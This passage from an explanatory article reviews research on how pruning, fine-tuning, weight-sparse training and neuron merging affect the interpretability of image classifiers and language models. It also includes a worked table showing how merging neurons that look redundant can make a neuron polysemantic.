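The number of interpretable neurons, out of 2,048, stayed about the same until only 16.8 percent of the weights were left. With further pruning, both that number and the network's accuracy gradually fell. With 89 percent of the weights gone, nearly 80 percent of the neurons that had been interpretable still were, and about 70 percent of those still responded to the same concept. Pruning therefore did little harm to interpretability but did not improve it. Frankle and Bau note that removing whole filters might give a different result. The smaller network might have too little capacity to form clear concepts, or the same number of interpretable neurons might make up a larger share of the total.

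von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, included the removal of whole filters in tests on GoogLeNet, another image classifier. They used an automatic score that measures how closely new images that excite a neuron strongly or weakly resemble known examples of each kind. The correlation between this score and the share of the network removed was only 0.092. They give no separate figure for filter removal, and the score itself is questionable, because networks that were right only 0.1 percent of the time could still score highly. As von Rad and Seuffert point out, a network that mainly distinguishes colours could have very predictable neurons and still be nearly useless as a classifier.

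### The effect of fine-tuning

Most compressed networks are also fine-tuned, which can change what their neurons respond to. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, separated the effects of compression and fine-tuning by fine-tuning an unpruned copy of DeiT-III, a successor to the image classifier DeiT-Base. For each of 100 classes, Zhang took the 50 neurons in the last MLP block with the largest estimated effect on that class and measured how well each neuron's activation distinguished images of that class from other images. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

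Zhang mean-ablated a random tenth of each version's nodes, which include MLP neurons and activations elsewhere in the network. The last column of the table shows how much of its accuracy each version kept.

| Version | Accuracy | Class separation | Accuracy kept after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 0.853 | 76% |
| Fine-tuned only | 81.6% | 0.773 | 74% |
| 70% of weights removed, then fine-tuned | 80.4% | 0.791 | 50% |
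| 90% of weights removed, then fine-tuned | 61.5% | 0.774 | 2% |

The neurons were less clear in the network with 70 percent of its weights pruned than in the original, but they scored slightly lower still in the copy that was only fine-tuned. In DeiT-Base itself, the pruned network's neurons scored slightly worse than those in the fine-tuned copy. Pruning therefore had no consistent effect on individual neurons here.

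Zhang also found a circuit for each class to test whether pruning leaves less to examine. With 70 and 90 percent of the weights removed, the circuits contained about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively. But they contained slightly more nodes, about 15.8 percent of the network compared with 15.0 percent before pruning. Even in the original model, explaining one class took about 11,000 nodes. Ablation also harmed the pruned models much more, which suggests that pruning had removed much of the network's spare capacity.

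Zhang's experiments removed weights, not neurons. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would remove only redundant neurons and measure the remaining ones before and after. If the removal method involves fine-tuning, the test would also need a control network that is fine-tuned without removing any neurons.

### Language models trained with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code with most of the weights held at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily send its output to many others, so training is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

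They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when they mean-ablated everything else. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

Some of these circuits are simple enough to describe completely. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

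1. A neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. A second neuron in that block is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may also have other roles. When Gao and colleagues checked nodes on the full range of training data, some, but not all, had exactly one meaning. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other roles.

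The 16-fold figure may overstate the gain, because it counts connections. Zhang's pruned circuits also had far fewer connections but no fewer nodes. The quotation-mark circuit is stronger evidence, since it has few connections and few nodes. Zhang also warns that circuits found with learned masks, the kind of search Gao and colleagues used, can implement rules that the full model doesn't use.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

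These results don't show that removing neurons makes a network easier to interpret. When Gao and colleagues made their models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, each neuron had fewer connections, the models predicted text better, and their circuits became smaller. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for several features. A wider network can represent more features with separate neurons. The sparse models also still contained frivolous neurons, because training left many neurons dead.

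Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparse connections, whereas pruning only removes weights from a computation already organised differently. This would explain why sparse training produced smaller circuits and pruning did not, but nobody has tested it by training Zhang's image classifier with sparse weights from the start. Gao and colleagues also estimate that their sparsely trained models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

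### How merging can blur a neuron's role

Merging neurons can make them harder to interpret if they behave alike only on the calibration data, the inputs an engineer uses to find redundant neurons. Suppose one neuron detects wheels and another detects lamps, and the calibration images show wheels and lamps only together, on cars. The two neurons always have equal activations on these images, so they look like duplicates.

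An engineer could refactor by keeping the wheel neuron and giving it both sets of outgoing weights, or fold the two neurons into one by averaging their incoming weights. On new images, the results differ:

| Image | Wheel neuron | Lamp neuron | Kept wheel neuron | Folded neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Street lamp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The folded neuron responds equally to bicycles and street lamps, so it is now polysemantic. The kept neuron still responds only to wheels, but its outgoing weights now signal a lamp whenever a bicycle activates it. The images that activate it most would look as clear as before, so a researcher who relied on them would miss the change. Merging exact copies avoids this problem because the copies have the same activations on every input.

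The risk may be greater in language models, where many neurons already have several roles. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B that activates on text from several well-separated groups of meanings. If two neurons like this share one role and the calibration text covers only that role, a redundancy test would miss their other roles. Broader data reduce the risk, though rare inputs may still be missing.

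There is some evidence of blurring in image classifiers, though from pruning rather than merging. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that light to moderate pruning kept visual concepts distinct, while aggressive pruning combined dissimilar visual patterns without much loss of accuracy.

Gao and colleagues faced the same problem when they simplified a circuit that counts nested brackets. They treated components that seemed redundant as one rescaled component, and warned that doing this carelessly can hide superposition. In one case, attention blocks in layers 2 and 3 wrote nearly the same signal to one entry of the token's vector. To check that the second signal was redundant, the researchers replaced it with a linear prediction from the first across the training data, not just on the bracket task. This raised the model's error by 0.0007 nats per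 token, compared with 0.004 when they set the second signal to zero. Using the prediction avoided more than four fifths of the increase in error, which is good evidence that the two signals had much the same role beyond the bracket task.
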